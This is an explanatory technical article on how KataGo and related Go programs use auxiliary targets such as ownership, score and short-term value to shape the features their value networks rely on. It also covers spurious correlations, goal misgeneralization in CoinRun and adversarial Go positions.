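# Auxiliary prediction targets and the features a value function relies on

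## How a value function learns from wins and losses, and what it can learn wrongly

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent improves by acting and receiving rewards. A value function is a learned estimate of how likely the agent is to win, or how much reward it will collect, from a given state. The state is the situation the agent faces, such as a Go position or a frame of a video game. Game programs use value functions to compare positions without playing each one to the end. In modern programs, a neural network computes the value and is usually trained on the final result. Many designers also train the network to predict other quantities, called auxiliary targets, such as which player will own each point of a Go board when the game ends. These extra predictions can affect how quickly the network becomes strong and which properties of a position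 its value depends on.

Much of the evidence comes from Go, in which Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a connected group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group, removing it from the board, by filling its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board. At the end, each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point they surround, which is called territory. White also receives komi, typically 7.5 points, as compensation for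 moving second. The player with the higher total wins, and the margin does not affect the result.

### Value, trunk and heads

Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition. The return G_t is the sum of all rewards from time t onward, where a reward k steps away counts γ^k times its size and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state s under a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, is the average return of an agent that starts in s and follows π:

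V^π(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]

In Go the only reward is the result z at the end of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so a value of 0.5 means a 75% chance of winning. The value also depends on the policy used to play. A value learned from games between copies of one program describes how games between those copies turn out, and an opponent with a different style can reach positions that rarely came up in those games.

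Older chess programs show clearly what a feature is. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, evaluated a position. Its programmers specified properties such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The program turned each one into a number, multiplied it by a weight and added up the products.

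A neural network has no such list and has to compute its own features from the raw board. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, whose design most later Go programs follow. The shared body of the network, called the trunk, processes the board through dozens of layers. Two small output parts, called heads, each use the trunk's features to make one kind of prediction. The policy head outputs 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. The value head reduces the features to 256 numbers, takes a weighted sum of them, and maps the result into the range from −1 to +1. The terms "features" and "weights" therefore still apply, but training now sets both.

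Training needs a single number for how wrong the outputs are. This is the loss, and in a network with several heads it is a weighted sum with one term per head, often with a penalty on large parameters added. For AlphaGo Zero it reads:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² compares the predicted value v with the result z. The sum runs over all moves a and compares the policy head's probabilities p with the probabilities π from the search; it is smallest when the two agree. The remaining term keeps the network's parameters θ small. AlphaGo Zero weights the value and policy terms equally. KataGo, an open-source program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), gives the value term a weight of 1.5 and adds terms for auxiliary targets.

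After each batch of positions, gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total error. Each head's error affects only that head's own parameters and those of the trunk, which all the heads share. An auxiliary target can therefore influence the value mainly through the trunk.

The AlphaGo Zero paper contains an early sign that learning to predict moves can improve a value function. Silver and colleagues trained networks on one fixed set of games, some with separate trunks for policy and value and some with a shared trunk. Sharing made move prediction slightly less accurate, but it reduced the value error and raised playing strength by about 600 Elo, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games. They attributed the gain partly to more efficient computation, but more importantly to training the trunk to support both predictions.

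The training data come from games the program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations. The policy head determines which continuations the search tries first. The value head evaluates each new position the search reaches, and the search averages these evaluations into its estimates for the moves that led there. The search explores a move more if its average stays high, and the share of the search each move received becomes the policy target π for that position. When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the final result from the perspective of the player to move. Training on these positions gives a better network, which plays the next batch of games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games this way in about three days, and *Learning to Play* (2026) still presents the same loop and loss as the standard method.

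### One result for two hundred positions

The value head gets worse data than the policy head. The search supplies a policy target at every move, while the value target is available only after the game ends, according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). An average game of Go lasts about 200 moves (*Neural Networks for Chess*, 2022), so about 200 positions share a single win-or-loss label.

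In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained AlphaGo's value network on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a label, so the network could memorize how each game had ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on games it had not seen. Training on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. AlphaGo Zero went back to using many positions per game. A side experiment in that project, on human games, avoided the memorization by training policy and value in one network and giving the value term a weight of only 0.01.

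Each game gives only one result, however many positions it contains. KataGo's main run produced about 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, or roughly 57 per game, so the number of games limits the value head more than the number of positions does. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) identifies this scarcity of independent value targets as a problem that can slow value training and, as a result, improvement in play.

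The label is also noisy. A player may lead comfortably at move 100 and lose the game through a blunder at move 180, and the position at move 100 then enters the training data as a loss. Even without a blunder, the label doesn't show which part of the board decided the game. Wu considers a game lost mainly because the network misevaluated one region of the board. From the result alone, he writes, the network can only "guess" which aspect of the position was responsible. The difference z − v shows that the value was too high, and the correction spreads over every feature that had raised it, including those that were accurate for their part of the board. These errors average out over very many games, but the network still learns to rely on whatever correlated with winning, which can include features that did not contribute to the win.

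### Reliable and unreliable features

A reliable feature helps determine the outcome and keeps predicting it when conditions change. An unreliable feature, or weak correlate, accompanies winning in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change.

In Go, which groups are alive is a reliable feature, because living groups and the territory they surround make up the score. The number of stones a player has captured is probably an unreliable one. Captures and wins tend to go together between weak players, but strong players sacrifice stones to gain more elsewhere, so the player with more captures may be losing. Silver and colleagues report that after three hours of training AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones, and that by 19 hours it had learned the basics of life and death, influence and territory. They looked at its games and not at the weights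 in its value head, so their report doesn't establish that its value function ever relied on the capture count.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) measured a value function directly in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin, the only source of reward. They trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents mostly ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The team then compared the learned value on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The policy and the value function relied on different unreliable features. When the team let the agent pass through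 the end wall, it ran on through all 114 times it got there, although the value peaked just in front of the wall.

Changing the training levels largely removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents improved greatly when just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. This remedy requires someone to know which cue is misleading, or to vary the levels enough to make it unreliable by chance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) documents the same failure in a maze, where a mouse trained to find cheese competently navigates to the corner where the cheese used to be. Auxiliary targets can instead leave the games as they are and change what the network has to predict about them.

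### Three ways to go wrong

A wrong value in an unusual position can come from three different faults inside the network, and they call for different repairs.

The reliable feature may be missing from the trunk. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn, yet AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. Theory gives one reason a feature might stay missing. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained on a task where the correct label depends on two inputs jointly, but a simpler cue also predicts it. The simple cue competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it, and when the cue's correlation with the label is as strong as possible, the cue always dominates. *Complexity Matters* (2024) finds a milder effect, in which both features develop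 side by side but the easy cue delays the harder one.

Alternatively, the trunk computes the feature the value head needs, but the head's weights are wrong and it relies on something else. The clearest demonstration comes from image classification. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where 95% of the birds appeared against a matching background. On the combination of bird and background where the networks did worst, accuracy was 73.8%. Replacing the background with plain grey raised it to 93.7%. When all the training birds had matching backgrounds, the corresponding figures were 38.4% and 94%. The networks could therefore already recognize the birds. They had started from general image training, which may have helped, though other datasets gave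 similar results without it.

Retraining only the last layer, on a small set where background and bird were no longer correlated, repaired much of the damage. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical and other images and found that the retrained models remained susceptible to misleading cues. Longer training does not reliably remove the weight on a misleading feature either. In the experiments of *Complexity Matters*, networks kept the misleading feature, and a stable weight on it, well after they had learned the right one.

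The remaining possibility is that the trunk computes a useful feature by a faulty rule. For example, the value head may rightly give a large weight to a feature for whether a group is alive. But the trunk computes that feature by a shortcut that works for the shapes that turn up in self-play and fails for some rare shape. Changing the head's weights does not help much, because the feature's value is wrong for that shape.

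These faults look alike from the outside. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched Go games for positions where adding one or two meaningless stones would make a program misjudge the position. They used a much deeper search to check that the stones really were meaningless. In 99% of the games, they found a position where one such stone threw KataGo's estimated chance of winning, made without search, off by at least 50 percentage points. The cause could be a faulty rule for life and death or a misplaced weight on some pattern that the stone disturbs, and the outputs alone can't show which. The errors in choosing moves seem to come from misplaced weight, because the networks relied too heavily on where the last stone had been played. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's move probabilities over two orderings of the recent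 moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks fell from 84% to 58%.

Examining the network's internals can better show why a value is wrong. One test is to fit a new linear classifier to the trunk's output, using data where the misleading cue no longer holds, and check whether it can recover the reliable feature. If it cannot, the feature is probably missing. If it can and the value is still wrong, the likely cause is the weights the value head gives to its features. If the classifier succeeds on ordinary positions but fails on a particular rare kind, the rule the trunk uses to compute the feature is at fault.

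The distinction matters for auxiliary targets because they act mainly on the trunk. Predicting the owner of every point directly trains the trunk to represent living and dead groups, which makes it a natural remedy for a missing feature, but it does not ensure that the value head uses that feature. The ownership labels also come from the same games as the wins and losses, so a shape that never occurs in those games gets no ownership labels either.

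### Speed and robustness

Auxiliary targets can therefore affect a network's sample efficiency and its robustness differently. Sample efficiency is how much experience or computation the network needs to reach a given strength, and robustness is how well its performance holds up when conditions change or an opponent looks for weaknesses.

CoinRun shows that faster learning doesn't guarantee that a value function relies on the right features. On the training levels, standing by the end wall predicted reward perfectly, so a method that only sped up learning would have reached the same wrong value sooner. Elo ratings can also miss errors in a value function. They average over the positions that come up in ordinary games between programs, so an error in a position that hardly ever comes up barely changes the rating.

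In tests of four Go programs by Lan and colleagues, KataGo was by far the strongest, winning more than 99% of its games against the runner-up, Leela Zero, at equal search. But adding two meaningless stones could push the value network's estimate off by at least 70 points in 94% of games for KataGo, compared with 84% for Leela Zero. KataGo was more robust than Leela Zero in its choice of moves, where robustness did follow playing strength. KataGo had trained with ownership and score targets, but the four programs differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether those targets helped or hurt its value network.

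## The extra targets KataGo predicts

Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo trains its network to predict the search's choice of move and the result of the game. The version Wu described in 2020 also predicts the owner of every point, the final score and the opponent's next move. Later versions added the search's evaluations over the coming turns and a softened copy of the move target. Each prediction has its own term in the loss, and these terms differ in how precisely they locate an error. Some of the predictions also help KataGo choose its moves.

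### Earlier programs with similar targets

Go programmers had tried versions of the original targets before KataGo. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001), worked on networks that predict the fate of each point on the board, which gives feedback for every point instead of one number per game. They used temporal-difference learning, where the network's evaluation of the next position helps to train its evaluation of the current one. If X_t is the position at time t, r_t is any reward received at that step, and f is the evaluation computed with parameters w, the target for f(X_t; w) is:

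r_t + f(X_{t+1}; w)

Training adjusts the network's weights w to shrink the difference between its evaluation of a position and a target based on its evaluation of the next position. The network gets feedback at every step without waiting for the game to end, but an error in its evaluation of the next position carries over into the target. KataGo's short-term targets involve a similar tradeoff.

Future-move targets come from Darkforest, a Go program that Tian and Zhu built at Facebook in 2016. They found that a network trained on existing games predicted moves better if it was also trained to predict moves further ahead. Ti-Rong Wu and colleagues (2018) then trained a "multi-labelled" value network for their program CGI. It predicted the final score and the chance of winning under 41 point handicaps. One finished game supplies all 41 labels, because the final margin determines who would have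 won under each handicap. According to David Wu, KataGo's developer, the additional labels reduced the mean squared error in predicting the results of human games and made CGI mildly stronger. As far as he knew, KataGo was the first program to publicly use ownership and score targets in self-play training.

### Who owns each point

When a self-play game ends, KataGo records which player owns each point. The label is 1 for the owner and 0 for the other player, or 0.5 for each if they share the point. KataGo's rules treat nearly every stone still on the board as alive, so a player who thinks a group is dead must capture it, except inside provably safe territory. The labels therefore come from the final board, without anyone having to judge life and death afterwards. Every position recorded from the game gets the same ownership labels.

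The loss is a cross-entropy at each point:

ownership loss = −(1.5 / b²) Σ_l Σ_p o(l,p) log ô(l,p)

Here b is the width of the board, l runs over its points and p over the two players. The label is o(l,p), and ô(l,p) is the predicted probability that player p will own point l. If one player owns a point outright, the loss at that point depends only on the logarithm of the probability given to that player. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

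Dividing by b² turns the sum over points into an average, so ownership as a whole has a nominal weight of 1.5, the same as the game result. Each point has a weight of about 0.0042 on a 19×19 board and 0.0185 on a 9×9 board, the smallest size in KataGo's first main run.

KataGo predicts ownership in a branch of the value head. The value head first reduces the trunk's features to a smaller set of numbers at each point, 48 in the largest network that Wu's paper describes. The ownership branch combines the numbers at each point into one prediction for that point. The branches for the result and the score use averages of the same numbers over the whole board. Ownership training can therefore affect the value prediction through this shared layer as well as through the trunk.

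However, the ownership prediction does not feed into the result prediction, so the network could give a group a 95% chance of surviving and still output a winning chance that makes sense only if the group dies. The two predictions agree only to the extent that training on the same games makes them agree.

### The final score

The score target is the final difference in points, from the perspective of the player to move. The network assigns a probability to each of 842 possible scores on a 19×19 board, from −420.5 to +420.5 in one-point steps. The range is wide enough for one player to own the whole board and also receive a very large komi.

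Two losses apply to this distribution. Wu calls the first "pdf", for probability density function:

pdf loss = −0.02 Σ_x p(x) log p̂(x)

The label p(x) is 1 for the actual score and 0 for every other, and p̂(x) is the predicted probability. Only the probability of the exact score matters here, so the network gets no credit for a near miss. The second, "cdf", compares cumulative distributions:

cdf loss = 0.02 Σ_x ( Σ_{y<x} [p(y) − p̂(y)] )²

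One of KataGo's losses for the predicted final score takes each possible score x and compares the predicted probability of a score below x with the actual result, which is 1 if the score was below x and 0 otherwise. It squares these differences and adds them up. A prediction far from the actual score gets a larger loss because it is wrong at many values of x.

Suppose two networks each give the actual score a probability of 10%. The first puts the remaining 90% on a score two points away, and the second puts it on a score 40 points away. The pdf loss is about 0.046 for both, but the cdf loss is about 0.032 for the first and 0.65 for the second. Training on the pdf loss alone would therefore ignore how far off a prediction was, while training on the cdf loss alone would push the network less strongly toward the exact score.

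The same head also predicts the mean and standard deviation of the final score. KataGo trains these two outputs to match the mean and standard deviation of the network's own predicted score distribution, so they add no information about the game. They give the search a quick summary of the distribution's 842 probabilities.

### What one lost group contributes

Consider a 19×19 position where Black is to move and has a group that accounts for 20 points, counting its stones and the territory inside it. The network gives Black a 95% chance of owning each of those points. White later kills the group, and all 20 points go to White. Each one contributes −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, before weighting:

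20 × 3.0 × 1.5 / 361 ≈ 0.25

For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the predicted log-odds equals the weight times the difference between the predicted probability and the label. At each of the 20 points in the lost group, this is 0.00416 × 0.95, or about 0.0039. If the network predicts the other 341 points correctly with 99% confidence, the derivative at each of those is only 0.00004, and the lost group receives about 85% of the total ownership correction. In a real middlegame, many other points are still unsettled and also produce errors, but the gradient from each error still enters the network at the point where the error occurs.

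Now suppose the game depended on this group, so the network also gave Black a 95% chance of winning. The result loss is −1.5 × ln 0.05, or about 4.5, which is 18 times the loss for the group's ownership. But the result branch uses only averages over the board, so its correction of 1.5 × 0.95 is split equally among the 361 points. Each point gets about 0.0039, before multiplication by the branch's own parameters, and only 5.5% of the correction goes to the group. Each point in the group gets as strong a signal from the result as from ownership, but every other point gets the same signal from the result, including those the network had predicted correctly.

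Both corrections then pass back through the trunk, where the features at a point depend on the stones around it. The trunk applies the same parameters at every point, so a correction from this group also changes how the network evaluates similar groups elsewhere on the board.

The score loss also increases. Losing the group moves 20 points from Black to White, which changes the margin by 40. If the network gave a 95% probability to Black winning by 13.5 and 5% to Black losing by 26.5, the cdf loss is about 0.72, nearly three times the ownership loss. But the score branch also works mainly from board-wide averages, so the score target shows how large the error was without showing where it occurred. Wu's argument about locating mistakes therefore applies much less to the score than to ownership.

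The ownership label can still mislead. A group may be safe in the position being evaluated and die 80 moves later because of a blunder. The label then trains the network to change a correct judgement about those specific points. Ownership targets narrow down which part of the board decided the game, but they don't show when it was decided.

### Evaluations over the coming turns

KataGo's short-term targets deal with that problem. Since a training run that began in January 2020, the network has also predicted averages of the values that the search will report on later turns. KataGo's methods page gives the target for a position at turn t as:

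(1 − λ) Σ_{t'≥t} λ^(t'−t) · (search value at turn t')

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. The search's value at the current turn gets a weight of 1 − λ, and every later turn counts λ times as much as the one before it. KataGo uses three settings of λ, with horizons of about 6, 16 and 50 turns on a 19×19 board and proportionally shorter ones on smaller boards. For the shortest horizon, λ is about 5/6, so the current turn and the next five make up two thirds of the average. Similar heads predict averages of the future score.

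In the earlier example, the player leading at move 100 throws the game away at move 180. With λ set to 1 − 1/n for a horizon of n turns, everything from move 180 onward has a weight of about 20% in the 50-turn target for move 100, 0.6% in the 16-turn target, and practically none in the 6-turn target. The shorter targets are therefore a steadier measure of how good the position was at move 100.

The short-term targets also depend on the program's own evaluations. If the network misjudges a shape and the search doesn't discover the mistake within a few turns, the short-term target repeats the error, although the final result can still contradict it. The methods page describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, where short-term targets contain less random noise but can be consistently wrong. If KataGo misjudges a shape throughout its own games, the 6-turn target would probably reinforce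 the error.

The weights on these heads have varied between training runs. An older configuration gave the final result a weight of 1.0, the 50-turn and 16-turn values 0.458 each, and the 6-turn value 0.125. A test in late 2022 compared that configuration with equal weights of 0.6 on all four. According to the methods page, adding the short-term heads and slightly reducing the weight on the final result made training slightly faster and predictions of the result slightly better, though the page presents the test as an illustration rather than careful proof.

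### The opponent's reply and the softened policy

The policy head has an additional output for the move the opponent will play next. Its target is the distribution of search effort that KataGo will record on the opponent's turn:

reply loss = −0.15 Σ_m π_opp(m) log π̂_opp(m)

The sum runs over all moves m, π_opp is the recorded distribution and π̂_opp is the prediction. The network predicts the reply before the current player has moved, so a good prediction must account for that player's likely moves. KataGo never uses the reply prediction to play. Wu included it for regularization, which discourages the network from fitting peculiarities of limited training data. He suggests that a program without an opponent could instead predict its own future actions or the behaviour of its environment.

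In March 2023, KataGo's main networks gained a head that predicts a flattened version of the ordinary move target, an idea suggested by a contributor who goes by lionfenfen. To make this target, KataGo raises every probability in the search's move distribution to the power 1/T, with T = 4, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. KataGo's methods page gives the example of a search whose top four moves have 60%, 36%, 3% and 1%. After flattening, they have roughly 30%, 26%, 14% and 11%, with the rest spread over other moves.

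The original target does little to train the network to rank the third and fourth moves correctly, because an error there hardly changes the loss. Such errors affect the loss more with the softened target. The flattened distribution contains no information missing from the original, but the methods page reports that it greatly speeds up policy learning and attributes the gain to better internal features. This suggests that a target can help by changing which errors add most to the loss, even if it provides no new information about the game.

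KataGo's methods page covers future moves, values and scores, and describes no head for predicting where the stones will stand on a later turn.

### The loss terms together

The full loss in Wu's 2020 version adds up the following terms:

| Prediction or penalty | Type of loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Game result | Cross-entropy | 1.5 |
| Current move | Cross-entropy with the search's distribution | 1 |
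| Opponent's next move | Cross-entropy with the search's distribution | 0.15 |
| Owner of each point | Cross-entropy, summed over points | 1.5 / b² |
| Exact final score ("pdf") | Cross-entropy | 0.02 |
| Cumulative final score ("cdf") | Squared difference, summed over scores | 0.02 |
| Mean of the predicted score | Huber loss | 0.004 |
| Standard deviation of the predicted score | Huber loss | 0.004 |
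| Sharpness of the score distribution | Square of a scaling factor | 0.0005 |
| Network parameters | Sum of squares | 0.00003 |

The Huber loss is half the squared error for errors of up to 10 points and grows linearly beyond that, so very large errors just after training starts don't disrupt it. The penalty on the scaling factor has a similar purpose. Another head predicts how much the search's value will vary, but its weight was zero or negligible.

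A target's nominal weight is a poor guide to how strongly it affects the trunk. The score terms have weights of only 0.02, but in the example above the cdf loss exceeds the ownership loss because it adds up errors over many possible scores. Wu chose the auxiliary weights by looking at the sizes of the losses and gradients during training. He wanted the auxiliary terms to average roughly 10% to 40% of the main policy and value terms on these measures, large enough to have an effect but small enough not to dominate. He could do only a few test runs, so he did not tune the weights carefully, and he calls them "mostly guesses". KataGo later gave the softened policy target eight times the weight of the ordinary one because its gradients are much smaller once the network predicts it reasonably well.

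In 2023 KataGo also began attaching two copies of every head to the trunk. One copy receives the trunk's features after a layer that standardizes their scale. It accounts for 80% of the loss weight, and so for most of the training signal that reaches the trunk, but KataGo uses it only in training. The other copy receives the features without that step, accounts for the remaining 20% and makes the predictions used in play.

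### Why the games continue to the end

Ownership and score labels require a finished board. AlphaZero and its reimplementation ELF OpenGo let the losing side resign during training to save computation. A resignation shows who lost, but not who would have owned the unsettled areas or what the final margin would have been.

Resignation can also distort the result label. If a program resigns whenever its own estimate falls low enough, the recorded loss will agree with that estimate even if the estimate was wrong. For example, if the network wrongly treats a living group as dead and the program resigns because of it, the game enters the training data as a loss and the mistake goes undetected.

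KataGo plays its training games to the end. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns in a row, it searches less as that chance falls further. It also records fewer of these positions, down to one in ten when the chance is close to zero. Wu found that playing on took only slightly more computation than resigning and produced cleaner targets.

A few recorded positions still have no ownership or score labels. At 2.5% of positions, KataGo tries an alternative move, searches the position that follows and records it without playing that branch to the end. The search's estimated winning chance replaces the game result, and the ownership and score predictions receive no correction. These branches show the network how to answer moves that the search would not normally play, so they are a likely source of unusual shapes. In 5% of games, KataGo also branches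 off early with one unusual move, choosing the best of 3 to 10 random moves. It plays those games to the end, so they supply complete labels.

### Which predictions affect KataGo's moves

KataGo predicts the opponent's reply and the ownership of the board to aid training, and neither prediction is part of the quantity that the search maximizes. Users also see the ownership predictions as a map of likely territory. The predicted score aids training too, but the search also uses it, because the quantity it maximizes rewards larger winning margins as well as wins.

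The search adds a score utility to the ordinary utility of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

u_score(x) = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final score and x₀ is the score the network predicts at the start of the search, so the formula rewards doing better than expected. The constant c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main run and 0.4 afterwards. Because x is unknown during the search, KataGo averages the formula over a bell curve with the predicted mean and standard deviation.

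On a 19×19 board with c = 0.4, a guaranteed gain of 10 points over the expected score is worth about 0.12. Moving from a certain loss to a certain win is worth 2, so this equals about 6 percentage points of winning chance. A gain of 100 points is worth only about 0.35, because the arctangent flattens out. The search therefore favours simple, likely points over gambles for huge margins. Wu wanted this behaviour for analysing human games and for games with a handicap. It also means that the network can still learn from the moves at the end of a decided game.

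When users objected to how KataGo displayed its predicted score, Wu, posting as lightvector, confirmed in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* that the old score would stay in the utility even if the program showed users a different number. He was nervous that replacing it would break the mathematical basis for adding the two utilities. To help people reading the analysis, he also offered to train a new target for how many points a position was from an even game, though this would slow training by making self-play several percent less efficient.

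The score utility also affects the training data, because it changes how much weight the search gives each move. Those weights become the policy targets and determine how the games continue. A training run without a score prediction cannot compute this utility from its own network, so removing the score target may change the games KataGo learns from as well as the features in its trunk.

Some later heads are also used in the search. One predicts the error in the network's short-term value, measured against the search's values over the next few turns, and KataGo gives less weight to evaluations with a large expected error. Another, the optimistic policy, learns mainly from positions where the player to move soon did much better than the network had predicted. A position gets about half weight if the value exceeded the prediction by 1.5 times the expected error, and about 2% weight if value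 and score both turned out as predicted. According to KataGo's methods page, using this policy in the search adds roughly 40 to 90 Elo. The page argues that the short-term targets may matter more for making such methods possible than for their effect on the value prediction.

### Training in 2026

Volunteers now generate KataGo's training games on their own computers. The current run began in November 2020, and KataGo's training site lists more than 95 million games and 4.7 billion recorded positions. In April 2026 the project started using a network with 40 blocks and 768 channels for self-play, which the contributors hzy and ZhiziGo had trained. It has twice as many blocks and three times as many channels as the largest network in the 2020 paper.

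KataGo began recording data for experimental action-value heads in version 1.16.0, released in April 2025. These heads estimate the value of individual moves, whereas the ordinary value head evaluates only the position. According to the site, the data is for research and possible improvements to the search.

KataGo's trunk is also changing. The May 2026 release notes for version 1.16.5 list experimental support for training transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and the project released a transformer-based network that summer. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports fewer misreads in complicated fights at essentially the same speed in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. That improvement came with a new trunk design, so it is not evidence about the auxiliary targets.

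### Predicting the parts of a result

Wu draws a rule of thumb from the ownership target. Training a network to predict separate events will probably help, he argues, when the outcome is their sum or depends on all of them, or at least one of them, happening. His reason is that a mistake about one event then produces a correction aimed at that event. Go fits this description because the owners of the points determine the score, which determines the winner.

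The rule doesn't explain all of KataGo's targets. The opponent's next move is not a component of the result, and the softened policy is a transformed copy of an existing target. Both may improve the trunk in other ways. In Wu's comparison runs, removing the ownership and score targets slowed learning, as did removing the target for the opponent's next move. But Wu removed ownership and score together, so we can't tell from those runs how much the location-specific feedback contributed by itself. Wu also notes that the rule will not always apply and that there is little theory about when additional targets help.

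His rule also covers events that are only strongly correlated with the outcome, and predicting these could speed up learning without making the network more robust. Predicting the number of captured stones, for example, would satisfy the rule early in training and might well speed up learning, but it would train the trunk to compute an unreliable feature. Ownership is a safer target because the rules of Go make it part of the result, whoever is playing.

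## Theory: why extra targets change which features are learned

Suppose a board has nine regions, and whoever holds at least five wins the game. Each side is equally likely to win each region, independently of the others. The regions are reliable features because together they determine the winner. Every position also shows an unreliable cue, such as which player has captured more stones, that matches the winner 80% of the time. The cue depends only on who wins, so among games with the same winner it is unrelated to how the regions are divided.

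### What each label rewards

The other eight regions split four against four with probability C(8,4)/2⁸ = 70/256, or about 27.3%. Region 1 then decides the game, so its owner always wins. In the remaining 72.7% of games the other regions have already settled the result, and the owner of region 1 matches the winner half the time. Overall, region 1 agrees with the winner in this share of games:

0.273 × 1 + 0.727 × 0.5 ≈ 63.7%

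On result labels, the cue is therefore the best single predictor, at 80% against 63.7% for any one region.

Now change the label to "who owns region 1". A feature that shows the owner of region 1 is right 100% of the time. The cue is right if the cue and region 1 both match the winner, or if neither does:

0.8 × 0.637 + 0.2 × 0.363 ≈ 58.2%

The training signal shifts in the same way. If features and labels are coded as +1 and −1, the first gradient step from zero weights moves each weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is how often the feature matches the label. With result labels, 2p − 1 is 0.60 for the cue and 0.27 for each region's feature. With the ownership labels for region 1, it is 0.16 for the cue and 1.00 for that region's feature.

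Irrelevant features also match the labels slightly more or less than half the time by chance, and this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of games. A region's feature needs about 13 times as many result labels as ownership labels to stand out equally well from the noise, since 1/0.273² ≈ 13. This is consistent with Wu's rule of thumb about predicting the parts of a result.

### Having a feature and relying on it

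With nine ownership targets, training strongly favors a trunk that computes all nine region features. But the loss doesn't remove the cue, which still helps predict the result and even helps slightly with predicting ownership while the region features are inaccurate. The value head can then use ten features, and its own training determines how much weight each one gets.

Even unlimited data may not bring the cue's weight to zero. Take a value head that can only compute a weighted sum and that trains on squared error. Let r = 0.273 be the correlation of each region with the result, and q = 0.6 that of the cue. The weights with the lowest error are:

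cue: q(1 − 9r²) / (1 − 9q²r²) ≈ 0.259

each region: r(1 − 0.259q) ≈ 0.231

The cue gets more weight than any region, although the regions fully determine the winner. A weighted sum of the regions is nine times as large for a nine–nil win as for a five–four win, but the label is 1 in both cases. The cue reduces the resulting error.

In a five–four game, the regions contribute a net 0.231 towards the true winner, and a misleading cue outweighs them. Such close games make up 252/512, or 49.2%, of the total. The following shares of correctly predicted winners result:

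| Features the value head uses | Cue matches winner 80% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Nine regions and the cue, weighted as above | 90.2% | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| Nine regions only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The region features make this value head much more robust than one with only the cue, but it is still vulnerable in the games that are hardest to evaluate. A head with a hidden layer could compute the majority exactly, so this reason for using the cue would not apply. Cross-entropy, which KataGo uses for the result, also removes this reason in the long run, because it does not penalize a large output for a clear win.

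Even then, the cue can keep its weight if data or training time is finite. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, where the reliable features fully determine the label and a two-valued cue is unrelated to those features among examples with the same label. The nine-region board meets these conditions once the trunk computes the regions. The paper finds two ways for the cue to keep its weight.

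Which features a classifier relies on depends partly on which examples the training set contains. If gradient descent on cross-entropy runs long enough on data that a linear classifier can separate, it approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gets every training example right by at least a fixed margin. Suppose that in the training games, the cue misleads only when the winner holds six regions or more. Using the regions alone takes a weight of 1 on each, for a sum of squares of 9. A weight of 0.5 on each region and 0.5 on the cue achieves the same margin with a sum of only 2.5. The max-margin classifier therefore gives the cue the same weight as each region, and its output for a five–four board with a misleading cue is zero.

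A large sample from this toy game would hardly ever have such a gap, because about one game in ten is both close and misleading. Real positions vary in far more ways, and a training set lacks many of the combinations. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the cue's weight depends on how much smaller the weights can be when they have to separate only the examples with a misleading cue, rather than all the examples. On features computed from images of handwritten digits, they found that the required weights grow with the number of examples, so smaller weights are enough to fit a small minority of misleading examples.

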